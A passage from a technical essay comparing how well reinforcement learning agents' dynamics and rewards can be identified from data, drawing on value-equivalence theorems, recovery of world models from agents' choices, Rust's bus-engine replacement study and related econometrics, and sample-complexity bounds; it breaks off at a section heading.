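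Zhang and colleagues prove this in general. For any extra training error δ, some predictor has exactly that error on the usual actions and δ divided by the transition margin on more varied ones. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a predictor. At σ = 0.1 this is still estimation error, which more data would reduce. In this example, though, the agent would need about a hundred times as many steps as with σ = 1 to estimate the action's effect equally well. At σ = 0, more data would not help.

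Their experiments follow the same pattern. When the state fully determined the action, the trained models predicted the results of the usual actions accurately and those of other actions badly. A planner that used these models to choose among a fixed set of action sequences often ended up far from where they predicted. This error nearly disappeared once the training actions varied enough.

Step-by-step reward labels have the same problem when the state fully determines the action. If the reward is 2z + a and the agent always chooses a = z, the labels show only that the reward is 3z when a = z.

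These results assume linear dynamics and observations that contain the whole state, but observations often omit part of it. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) uses a simulated jet engine in which dirt on the parts masks slow wear, and maintenance occasionally clears the dirt. An encoder trained by reinforcement learning tracked the dirt, since the policy had to react to it, and discarded the wear. An encoder trained to predict observations recovered the wear better but ignored the dirt, so dense observations did not recover the whole state here.

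### Values for different goals

An action's value depends on where the action leads, so a table of values contains information about the dynamics. But different dynamics can produce the same values, which researchers call value equivalence. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the goal, where the value of a cell d steps from the goal is γ^d. An action's value therefore shows whether the action brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of two equally distant cells it leads to.

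The relation between values and dynamics is the Bellman equation. For a given goal,

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′),

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s (its "Q-value"), the sum runs over all next states, and M(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′ plus γ times the value of being there. Given the values, the policy and the reward function, only the probabilities are unknown, and each goal supplies one equation about them.

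Suppose an action has value 1 and can lead to three states, with M = 0, 1 and 2. It might always lead to the state with M = 1, or lead to each of the other two half the time. If the observer knows that every action has one certain result, only the state with M = 1 fits. Letcher and colleagues prove that in such deterministic environments, a single goal is enough to determine the dynamics for almost every reward function. The maze is one of the exceptions because some of its cells tie, and adding a little random noise to the rewards breaks the ties.

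When actions have random results, the observer needs more goals to supply more equations. Suppose the three states have M = 0, 1 and 0 under a second goal. The action's value for that goal is then the probability of the middle state, and since the three probabilities sum to 1, the values for the two goals determine all of them. In general, having as many goals as states is enough for almost every choice of rewards. If each action has at most N possible next states, N − 1 goals are enough when the observer knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 are enough when the observer does not.

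Identifying the dynamics can require action values for several goals, even when the values for one goal are known under every discount factor and policy. Suppose an action leads to one of three states where the agent then stays forever, collecting 0, 1 or 2 per step. Probabilities of 1/3 each give an average of 1 per step, and so do 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The action therefore has the same value under both sets of probabilities, whatever the discount factor or later policy. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any single reward function over four or more states, some environments have this ambiguity. By contrast, Cao and colleagues showed that observing noisily rational behavior for the same reward under two discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant. Varying the goal helps identify dynamics roughly as varying the environment helps identify rewards.

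Letcher and colleagues also built P-learning, a method for extracting dynamics from a trained agent. It starts with a guess at the dynamics and adjusts it until the Bellman equation holds as nearly as possible for every goal, without any further data from the environment. Where the goals don't determine the dynamics, the simplest version keeps the initial guess.

They tested it on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They extracted the dynamics from an agent and used them to plan for two goals outside the agent's training set.

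| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Every move succeeds | 1 | Optimal |
| Half of all moves turn 90 degrees left or right | 4 | Within about 1 percent of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1 percent of optimal |

The first result used noise in the rewards to break ties, and the second used the knowledge that moves reach only neighboring cells. In the third, 20 goals were enough, although the general guarantee requires 68. This may be because most moves in that version are still deterministic.

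Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has a continuous state space, for which the theory requires infinitely many goals of the kind used. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on four, all target positions for the fingertip. The agents' values were inaccurate, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted dynamics had an error of only 0.00012. Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction method, which predicts the next state as the current state plus a learned change that is small at the start of training. The arm moves little in one step, so this prediction is good even before training. But a model in which nothing moved would be useless for planning, and plans made with the extracted dynamics were close to optimal even when the new goal was to reach a certain joint velocity, which no training goal had involved.

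In another task, driving a car up a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on target positions and another on target velocities. The dynamics extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models of the world. That seems right, though two models that share most of their errors probably also share a source of error, such as the extraction method or the network design.

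### Optimal actions for every reward

An observer who sees only an agent's optimal actions, but can change its rewards, can measure how much better one action is than another. The observer offers a bonus for the worse action and raises it until the agent switches. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) asks what the observer would learn about the dynamics from the optimal actions for every possible reward.

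The answer depends on the kind of reward. If rewards depend on the state and the action, the optimal actions determine exactly how much better each action is than any other, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. They still leave many possible dynamics. Write P(s, a) for the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state s. Batra proves that dynamics P′ lead to the same optimal actions as P for every state-action reward exactly when

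P′(s, a) = [P(s, a) + (1/γ) e(s)(L − I)] L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each sum to 1. Here e(s) is a row with a 1 in the position of state s and 0 everywhere else, and I is the identity matrix. The same L applies to every state and action, and it converts values under P into values under P′, so that V′ = LV. Any such L works as long as the resulting probabilities are not negative.

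Batra gives an example with two states (0 and 1), two actions (a and b), γ = 0.8, and an L with rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). With these values, the formula turns a probability p of moving to state 0 into (10/9)p − 1/12 if the agent starts in state 0, and into (10/9)p + 1/18 if it starts in state 1. The following two sets of dynamics are therefore indistinguishable.

| Start and action | Chance of moving to state 0 under P | Chance under P′ |
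|---|---|---|
| State 0, action a | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| State 0, action b | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| State 1, action a | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| State 1, action b | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Under P′, the choice of action has a larger effect on where the agent goes. In state 0, the two actions' transition probabilities differ by 0.20 instead of 0.18. But the gap between the values of states 0 and 1 is only nine tenths as large, which exactly cancels the larger effect (0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18).

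Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it starts in state 0 and nothing in state 1. The value gap between the states is 0.868 under P and 0.781 under P′. In state 0 the agent prefers a, which is more likely to keep it there. The bonus for b at which it would switch is 0.8 × 0.18 × 0.868 = 0.125 under P and 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.781 = 0.125 under P′. For every reward of this kind, an agent that believed P′ when P was true would act optimally, even though it would be wrong about the results of every action.

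Some changes to the task would make the error matter. With γ = 0.5, for example, the same calculation gives bonuses of 0.082 and 0.085, so the two sets of dynamics no longer lead to the same choices.

If rewards could depend on the next state, the observer could also use them to test the transition probabilities. Suppose action a in state 0 gives a reward of 0.52 when it leads to state 0 and −0.48 when it leads to state 1, and there are no other rewards. Under P, the expected reward of a is 0.48 × 0.52 − 0.52 × 0.48 = 0, so the agent is indifferent between a and b. Under P′, it is −0.03, so the agent avoids a. Batra proves that rewards of this kind identify the transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions. In a state with only one action, the probabilities can remain unidentified, but only if a reward for visiting that state would never change any optimal action elsewhere.

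Optimal actions reveal the least about dynamics when rewards depend only on the state. In another of Batra's examples, action a leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 from state 0 and 0.3 from state 1, while action b does so with probability 0.6 and 0.5. Changing these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2 for a, and to 0.5 from both states for b, doesn't alter any optimal action. The agent always takes b if state 1 has the higher reward and a if it has the lower.

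So letting rewards depend on the next state makes the dynamics easier to identify when the observer sets the rewards, because the observer can test the dynamics in more ways. It also makes an unknown reward harder to infer, as Skalse and colleagues showed, because there are more reward values to infer.

Nobody can observe an agent under every possible reward. Two open problems are how much a finite set of tasks would reveal and what happens when the agent's actions are only approximately optimal.

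### Choices between long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover dynamics from agents that are far from optimal. The agents are given goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and the observer sees only their actions. The method gives an agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its first action which one it is pursuing.

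For example, suppose the plate comes out of the wash clean nine times in ten. We give the agent a choice: press the left button and then try to get at most k clean results in ten washes, or press the right button and then try to get more than k. "More than k" is the better choice when k = 8, with a 74 percent chance of success, and "at most k" is better when k = 9, with a 65 percent chance. A good agent therefore switches buttons between k = 8 and k = 9, so we can infer that the chance of a clean plate is roughly 0.9, and we can get a finer estimate by using more washes.

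Suppose the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can then estimate any transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.9 and n = 101, this is 0.042 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. Long goals therefore matter more than a high success rate. If an agent's goals concern only the very next state, even perfect performance puts no useful limit on any transition probability.

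Lu, Wu and colleagues (*World Models in Pieces*, 2026) object that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, it has no minimum success rate above zero that holds for all goals once the goals are long enough. They propose certifying one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. The guarantee for certified transitions is stronger than the original one, but for uncertified transitions, a wrong model can fit the same behavior. The certification procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input, so an evaluator can use it to check whether an agent knows that probability, but not to discover an unknown one.

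The objection is fair, but the original method seems to work fairly well even for agents that succeed at some goals and fail at others. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, yet the average error in the recovered dynamics was low. The error also shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals on average, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

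*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. In such environments, the agent's choices may not reveal the hidden dynamics if its goals are stated only in terms of what it observes.

Richens and colleagues point out a parallel with inverse reinforcement learning, where finding the reward can take several environments, just as finding the dynamics takes several goals. The theorem shows only that the policy contains information about the dynamics, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't limit which goals the agent might adopt, because the observer supplies them.

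### The same share left open

To compare the two ambiguities, suppose there are n states with m actions each. The dynamics have mn(n − 1) free parameters, since each of the mn state-action pairs has n transition probabilities that sum to 1. Batra shows that if every transition has positive probability, the indistinguishable dynamics nearby form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions, which is 1/m of the total. A reward that depends on the state and action has mn parameters, and a single noisily rational policy leaves n of them free, which is also 1/m of the total.

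With 100 states and 4 actions, the dynamics have 39,600 free parameters. Knowing the optimal actions for every state-action reward function leaves 9,900 of them undetermined. That is a quarter, the same share as for the reward, which has 100 undetermined parameters out of 400.

The shares match because choices reveal only how the actions in a state compare with each other, and m actions allow m − 1 independent comparisons. This leaves the reward undetermined by one number per state and the dynamics by n − 1 numbers per state, which make up the matrix L.

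The two results are parallel but not equivalent, because they rest on very different data. The reward result uses one policy for one reward, from a noisy agent in a known environment, while the dynamics result uses the optimal actions for infinitely many known rewards. A share of the dimensions is also not the same as a share of the information, as Batra warns. Depending on the task, 9,900 unknown probabilities could matter a lot or very little.

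Still, the parallel makes it hard to maintain that dynamics are identifiable by nature and rewards are not.

| What the learner sees | Still open in the reward | Still open in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| The reward and next state of every step, with every action tried | Nothing | Nothing |
| The reward and next state of every step, with one action per state | Rewards of untried actions | Results of untried actions |
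| Only choices, from the data just described | One number per state | n − 1 numbers per state |

In each row, the reward and the dynamics have the same kind of gap, which suggests that most of the asymmetry comes from how people usually collect the data. Learners usually see the next state at every step but seldom see the reward. If they instead saw every reward but had to infer from an agent's choices where its actions led, the dynamics would be ambiguous instead of the reward.

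## Economic estimates in which transitions are observed and payoffs are inferred

Economists have been estimating dynamics and rewards, which they call payoffs, from the same records since the 1980s. Their standard tool is the dynamic discrete choice model, in which someone repeatedly picks from a short list of options and each choice affects the situation they face next. As in Kang's setup, the data on dynamics and rewards have exactly the same density and cover exactly the same states.

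### Harold Zurcher's buses

The classic example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. A worn engine cost more to run and was more likely to break down, but replacing it cost about $8,000. Rust fitted a model of these decisions to ten years of monthly records on 104 buses.

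The state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Estimating the dynamics takes little more than counting how often buses move between intervals. A bus stayed in the same interval in 35 percent of months, moved up one in 64 percent, and moved up two in 1 percent. A replacement sets the mileage back to zero.

Rust had no such record of the payoffs. Running costs include maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus what Zurcher thought the company lost when breakdowns annoyed its passengers. Rust notes that with data on maintenance and operating costs, he could have estimated those costs directly by regression. Without the data, he had to infer all the running costs from when Zurcher replaced engines. This is difficult because Zurcher might replace an engine late if old engines are cheap to run, if new ones are expensive, or if he doesn't care much about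 future costs.

Rust estimated the model with two discount factors. At 0.9999, Zurcher cares about next month almost as much as this one, and at 0 he ignores the future. The costs are in units set by the amount of randomness in Zurcher's choices.

| Estimate | Discount factor 0.9999 | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in the same mileage interval | 0.3489 | 0.3488 |
| Chance of moving up one interval | 0.6394 | 0.6394 |
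| Cost of replacing an engine | 9.76 | 7.31 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | 0.0026 | 0.0703 |

Changing the discount factor changes the estimated rise in running costs by a factor of 27 but has almost no effect on the dynamics. Rust used the actual price of a replacement to convert the estimates for the newer buses into dollars. Monthly costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles with the high discount factor, and by about $126 with a discount factor of 0, which is hard to believe.

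The high discount factor seems to fit the records better only because Rust assumed that costs rise linearly with mileage. When he let each of the 90 mileage intervals have its own cost, the two discount factors fitted equally well.

When the records of Zurcher's choices and the odometer readings are equally dense and cover the same states, the choices determine the costs less fully than the readings determine the dynamics. This problem would not arise if a company logged its full costs every month.

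The payoff estimates were also unreliable at high mileages, where there were few buses. One cost formula implied that Zurcher would replace engines much more often beyond 300,000 miles, and another implied that he would do so less often beyond 350,000. Both fitted the data about equally well. Rust decided between them by showing Zurcher several curves and asking which looked like his own behavior. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at a replacement rate of 7 or 8 percent a month. The mileage model is easier to extend to old engines, but that also requires assuming that a bus covers the same distance in a typical month however worn its engine is.

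### What a researcher has to assume

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the observed transitions "directly identify" the dynamics. They also restate a negative result, going back to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), that choices determine the payoffs only after the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks that affect choices, and the payoff of one option in every state. Exactly one payoff function then fits the choices, but a different discount factor would lead to a different payoff function that fits just as well.

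The last requirement is needed because, as Cao and colleagues found, noisily rational behavior leaves one number per state free. Zurcher had two options in each of 90 mileage intervals, so 90 of the 180 payoffs can be chosen freely. Researchers often choose them by setting the payoff of one option to zero in every state.

The shocks represent what the decision-maker knows but the records omit. Across the fleet, Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, so mileage alone cannot explain his decisions. He may have heard from a driver that a bus was running badly, or had no free service bay that month. Rust assumed a distribution for these shocks that produces the same choice formula as noisy rationality.

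This assumption matters most for rare choices. If someone picks one of two options only 0.1 percent of the time, that option must be worse by 3.8 standard deviations of the difference between the shocks under Rust's distribution, but by only 3.1 under a normal distribution. Christensen and Connault point out in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) that researchers usually pick the distribution for computational convenience and often cannot test it with the data. Predictions about new conditions can be especially sensitive to this choice, since they may depend on events too rare to appear in the data. Christensen and Connault therefore compute the smallest and largest predictions over a range of distributions near the assumed one.

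The shocks also limit how much of the dynamics can be learned from the records. Counting transitions works for mileage, but not for unrecorded parts of the state, such as a failing component. Rust assumed that one month's shocks are related to the next month's only through mileage, and his own test rejected this assumption for the newer buses.

Wrong assumptions about recorded transitions are easier to detect from data than wrong assumptions about payoffs. Rust assumed that a bus's mileage in one month does not help predict its mileage in the next. A regression on the raw odometer readings showed that it does, although the effect was no longer significant once he grouped the readings into intervals. By contrast, Abbring and colleagues note that data on choices and states cannot reject the assumption that one option has a payoff of zero.

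Economists explicitly state the assumptions they use to infer payoffs. A neural network trained to infer payoffs from the same records would rely on its inductive bias instead, and the identification results do not predict which payoffs that bias would favor.

### Which predictions survive

Economists mostly estimate payoffs to predict what people would do under a new policy, and some of these predictions are the same for every payoff function that fits the data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions these are.

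In their example, a firm decides each period whether to be in a market. It pays an entry cost when it enters, pays a fixed cost in each later period that it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Demand can be high, medium or low, and the discount factor is 0.95. The researcher knows the firm's profits before fixed costs from price and quantity data, but has to infer the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value from the firm's choices. To get an answer, researchers typically assume that either the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero, but in this example neither is.

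| | Truth | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with entry costs cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

All three sets of payoffs produce identical behavior before the policy changes because they differ only by potential shaping. Setting the scrap value to zero removes the 10 the firm would receive on leaving. To compensate, the payoff on entering rises by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which turns an entry cost of 9 into a gain of 0.5.

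The fixed subsidy has the same effect in every model. It adds a known amount to the firm's long-run gain from always being active rather than always staying out, and that gain can be inferred from the firm's choices. The effect of a percentage cut depends on the size of the entry cost, which cannot be inferred from those choices. In the true model, the cut is worth 0.9. In the model with no fixed cost, it is worth more than 11, so the firm almost always enters. In the model with no scrap value, entering brings a small gain instead of a cost, so the cut reduces that gain and acts as a tax.

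Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only a few changes to payoffs are safe whatever the dynamics are. Researchers can add known amounts, multiply every payoff by the same number, or add the same constant to all of them. Removing an option is also safe if the states and the transitions for the other options stay the same. Other changes to payoffs are safe only if the dynamics satisfy special conditions, which researchers can check by estimating the dynamics.

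Rust's own prediction of how many engines Zurcher would replace at other prices may fail this test. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the observed choices do not determine this number if the cost of a replacement can vary with the old engine's mileage and the new policy raises that cost by a percentage. Rust avoided the problem by assuming that the cost was the same at every mileage, but his predictions still depended on the discount factor. The two versions of his model predicted the same number of replacements at the actual price of parts, $4,343, but the version with a discount factor of 0 predicted more at low prices and fewer at high ones.

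Predictions about changes to the dynamics are usually unreliable, as when the destinations were swapped in the two-move example. But a prediction can be reliable if the change affects only payoffs that someone has measured. For example, if high, medium and low demand become equally likely every period, all three models of the firm predict an 87.0 percent chance of entry, because demand affects only the profits that the researcher knows from prices and quantities.

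Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on whether American landowners planted crops. They first estimated the model by assuming, as earlier work had, that there are no switching costs when a field is left out of crops. They then dropped this assumption and used farmland sale prices to measure the land's long-run value to its owner. This requires assuming that sale prices equal that value, but if they do, the data reject the first model.

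Both models predict that a permanent 10 percent rise in crop returns would eventually increase the area planted by roughly 6 percent. They agree because the researchers had data on crop returns and could estimate from owners' choices how strongly owners respond to them.

A fertilizer tax increases cropland in the first model and reduces it in the second. Leaving a field fallow for a year restores nutrients and saves fertilizer, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues represented the tax as an increase in the cost of planting crops two years running, equal to a tenth of what a fallow year saves. In the first model, planting costs an average of $722 an acre after a crop and $2,584 after a fallow year. A fallow year therefore appears to make planting more expensive, and the tax becomes a subsidy of about $186 an acre. In the second model, the costs are $1,229 and $1,119, so the tax is about $11. An error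 like this would be hard to notice in practice, because both models use the same choice data and the first looks reasonable until someone checks it against land prices.

### Restricting the payoffs

Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) write in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that the discount factor and the arbitrary payoff assumptions cause problems in structural models of forward-looking agents generally. Recent work tries to replace the arbitrary assumptions with ones that economic theory supports.

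Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, use assumptions about the shape of the payoff function, for example that a farmer earns more when crops are more profitable. For each possible discount factor, the researcher works out which payoffs would explain the choices, and rules out the discount factor if none of those payoffs has the required shape. Stronger assumptions, for example that doubling all prices doubles the payoff, give equations instead of inequalities. If there are more independent equations than states, they usually leave only a finite number of possible discount factors, each with a single payoff function. The researcher does not have to set any option's payoff to zero.

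When applied to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023, the method narrowed the discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848 for one group of farmers, who planted corn after corn about 40 percent of the time. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99. The result covers only one group in one county, but it suggests that the usual assumption can be wrong by enough to matter.

Another approach is to compare people's choices in two situations with the same immediate payoff but different futures. Any difference in their choices shows how much they care about the future. Abbring and colleagues use this approach to study people who give extra weight to the present, which adds a second discount parameter. Two such comparisons narrow the pair of parameters to a finite number of possibilities. In simulations, however, only the product of the two parameters was easy to estimate precisely,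 so estimates of each parameter can still have large errors even when the ambiguity is removed in theory.

Richer choices also help. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) considers people who choose both whether to work and how much to spend. Unlike a yes-or-no decision, the amount they spend typically reveals how much they value a little more spending. But Kalouptsidi and colleagues caution that continuous choices reveal only how payoffs change, not their level, so predictions that depend on the level can still be wrong.

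When no restriction is strong enough to give a single answer, a researcher can report the full range of possible answers. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to compute this range. For a policy effect that is a single number, such as the average gain in welfare, the range is an interval.

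## Comparisons in which rewards are labeled as densely as transitions

Economists report ranges because their data don't include the payoffs. Timor and colleagues came closest to testing the case where payoffs are recorded. They trained a dynamics model and a reward model on steps from the same environment, with direct labels for both the dynamics and the reward at every step.

### Learning two random networks

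The environment is artificial. A state is a list of 12 numbers and an action is a list of 4. Two small neural networks, the "teachers", define the rules. One takes the state and action and outputs the next state, and the other outputs the reward. Their weights are random and never change. Two "student" networks of the same size then learn to imitate the teachers, each from N labeled steps. Timor and colleagues measured each student's average squared error on 5,000 held-out steps. They repeated this 100 times at each of seven values of N between 2,000 and 200,000, and fitted a power law to each set of errors:

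dynamics error = 0.34 × N^−0.11

reward error = 90.4 × N^−0.96

Under the fitted laws, going from 2,000 to 200,000 labels multiplies the dynamics error by 100^−0.11 = 0.60 and the reward error by 100^−0.96 = 0.012. Both label counts are within the range that the experiment covered. The table shows the errors that the fitted laws imply.

| Labels | Dynamics error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (extrapolated) | 0.205 | 1.09 |
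| 2,000 | 0.147 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.123 | 0.013 |
| 200,000 | 0.089 | 0.0007 |

The two columns have different units, so they can't be compared directly. The dynamics error is the squared distance between the predicted and true next states, summed over 12 coordinates. The reward error is in squared units of reward, so expressing the same rewards in cents instead of dollars would make it 10,000 times larger. A change of units affects only the constant in front of the power law, so the exponents can be compared. The reward exponent is about nine times the dynamics exponent.

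### Why the reward was easier to learn

Timor and colleagues note that the gap is consistent with the reward being one number and the next state being a vector, and that its size depends on the dimensions and networks they used. But the number of outputs doesn't obviously explain a difference in exponents. If each of the 12 coordinates were as easy to learn as the reward, the total error would be about 12 times as large but would fall at the same rate.

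A mismatch between teacher and student probably matters more. The dynamics teacher passes its output through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, but the dynamics student doesn't. The dynamics student therefore can't copy its teacher exactly however much data it gets, while the reward student can. As the dynamics student's error approaches its minimum above zero, it falls more and more slowly, so a power law fitted to it will have a small exponent.

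The tanh also makes these dynamics unusually abrupt. Based on a rough calculation from the size of the random weights, its inputs are typically around 20 in magnitude, and tanh(3) is already 0.995. Most coordinates of the next state would then be very close to −1 or 1 and flip between them as the state changes, which is hard for a small network to imitate.

The gap disappears in another set of tests in the same paper, on 30 systems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. The fitted exponents there were between 0.97 and 1.05 for the dynamics and between 0.99 and 1.08 for the reward. So the factor of nine reflects one pair of random networks more than a general difference between rewards and dynamics. Still, the reward was no harder to learn than the dynamics in either set of tests, and it was much easier in one.

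### How errors build up over a rollout

A planning agent uses its dynamics model repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next one. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout. Timor and colleagues prove a bound on how far the return predicted by a rollout can be from the real one. Let ε_rew and ε_dyn be the largest errors that the two models make on any single step. For deterministic dynamics, the predicted and real returns differ by at most

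ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γK / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL)].

Here L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, including the effect of the policy choosing different actions in them. K is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between states, again including the policy's effect. The bound applies only if γL is below 1.

The proof follows the distance between the real state and the predicted one. After one step it is at most ε_dyn. The next step stretches that distance by up to L and adds a new error, giving ε_dyn(1 + L), and after t steps the limit is

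ε_dyn(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

Ten steps can produce ten times the one-step error when L = 1, and 16 times when L = 1.1. The reward model's output never goes back into the rollout, so a wrong reward at step 3 has no effect on step 4, and each step adds at most ε_rew before discounting. With γ = 0.9 and K = L = 1, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by 90.

This bound describes the worst case. It held in all 525 systems that Timor and colleagues tried, but the median system's error was about 65 times smaller than the bound. Training can also reduce the compounding of errors. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* describes a method that trains the dynamics model to predict the real next state from states it generated itself, so that it learns to correct its own errors. The method has a better guarantee than ordinary training only when the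 dynamics are deterministic and the agent chooses its actions without regard to the state.

The bound gives less assurance about rewards than it seems to, because ε_rew is the largest error on any state, including states the agent never saw in training and impossible states that a flawed dynamics model generates. The experiment measured the average error over ordinary held-out steps, which does not limit the error elsewhere.

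Timor and colleagues also use the bound to decide how to divide a budget between the two kinds of label. The division is best when an extra dollar spent on either kind reduces the bound by the same amount. With the exponents from the random networks, the number of reward labels should grow as the number of dynamics labels to the power 1.11/1.96 = 0.57. An agent with a hundred times as many transitions would need only about 14 times as many reward labels. If direct reward labels are available, having fewer of them than transitions may be a good use of the budget. With equal exponents, as in the linear systems, the two numbers should grow in proportion.

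### Why theorists often treat the reward as known

Statistical theory also treats directly observed rewards as easier to learn than transitions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) begins its treatment of unknown environments by assuming that the agent knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities, since unknown rewards are "comparatively straightforward".

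Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, analyze how many samples a learner needs when it can sample any state and action. If rewards have no noise, one sample per state-action pair reveals the whole reward function, so 100 states and 4 actions require 400 samples. If rewards are noisy, finding a policy within ε of the best possible return requires about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) reward samples per pair, leaving out constants and logarithms. The transitions require about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples per pair, which is 100 times as many at γ = 0.99.

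The extra factor arises because a random transition can change the return more than a random reward can. Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1, so noise in one reward changes the return by at most 1. An unlucky next state can change every later reward, and at γ = 0.99 the return can be as high as 100.

The 100-state problem also has 99 transition probabilities to learn for every reward. A next-state label carries more information than a reward label, but not 99 times more. Learning which of 100 equally likely states came next provides 6.6 bits (a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely). A reward that is either 0 or 1 provides at most one bit.

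But an agent with a single known goal doesn't need all those probabilities. It only needs the average value of each action's results for that goal, which is one number per action. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such an agent can find a near-optimal plan even when it has too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities with useful accuracy.

An agent needs accurate estimates of the dynamics when its goal could be anything. In *reward-free exploration*, an agent first explores without seeing rewards, then must plan well for any reward function it is given, with no further data. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that the number of episodes this requires grows with S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a single reward function specified in advance, it grows with SA. Preparing for any goal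 therefore takes about S times as much data, or 100 times as much in the example.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that any method needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes when the transition probabilities can differ at each of an episode's H steps. Existing algorithms already achieve this bound up to logarithmic factors. If the reward will come from a predetermined class of moderate size, H³SA/ε² episodes, fewer by a factor of S, are enough for small ε.

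Jin and colleagues also explain why having to learn the rewards from observations adds little to the amount of data an agent needs. To learn the dynamics, the agent has to try every action many times in every state it can reach with reasonable probability. If each of those visits comes with a reward label, the agent can learn the reward function from the same data. They conclude that learning the reward is "typically not the statistical barrier".

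In these problems, knowledge of the world that would serve any goal takes more data to learn than the goal itself, which is the reverse of the asymmetry in *AGI Ruin*. But the theory treats each state as a separate entry in a table, so the agent learns nothing about one state from data on another. The theory can explain how much data the agent needs for the states it visits, but not how the reward and dynamics models generalize to new ones.

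### Labels that are almost always zero

A reward label at every step doesn't guarantee an accurate reward model. *DreamSmooth* (2023) describes failures of DreamerV3, an agent that trains on the predictions of a learned world model and reward model. In RoboDesk, where a simulated robot performs a series of tasks, the reward model did not reliably detect when the robot had finished the second task, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. In a simulated earthmoving task, the reward model failed to predict the rewards for dumping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped the rocks outside it. *DreamSmooth* identifies reward prediction as a bottleneck for learning in such environments.

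These rewards are sparse, so nearly every step earns nothing. If one step in 500 earns a reward of 1, a model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of only 0.002, even though it misses everything the agent is supposed to achieve. Each label provides about 0.02 bits on average, so 500 labels provide about 10 bits, not much more than a couple of next-state labels in the 100-state example.

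This problem is estimation error caused by a shortage of informative labels, not of labels in general. It looks like a counterexample to the finding that rewards are easier, but it doesn't involve ambiguity, because the rare labels identify exactly which steps earned the reward, and more of them would help. The smooth random reward in Timor and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed this problem, and an average error on held-out steps would tend to hide it.

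### The experiment nobody seems to have run

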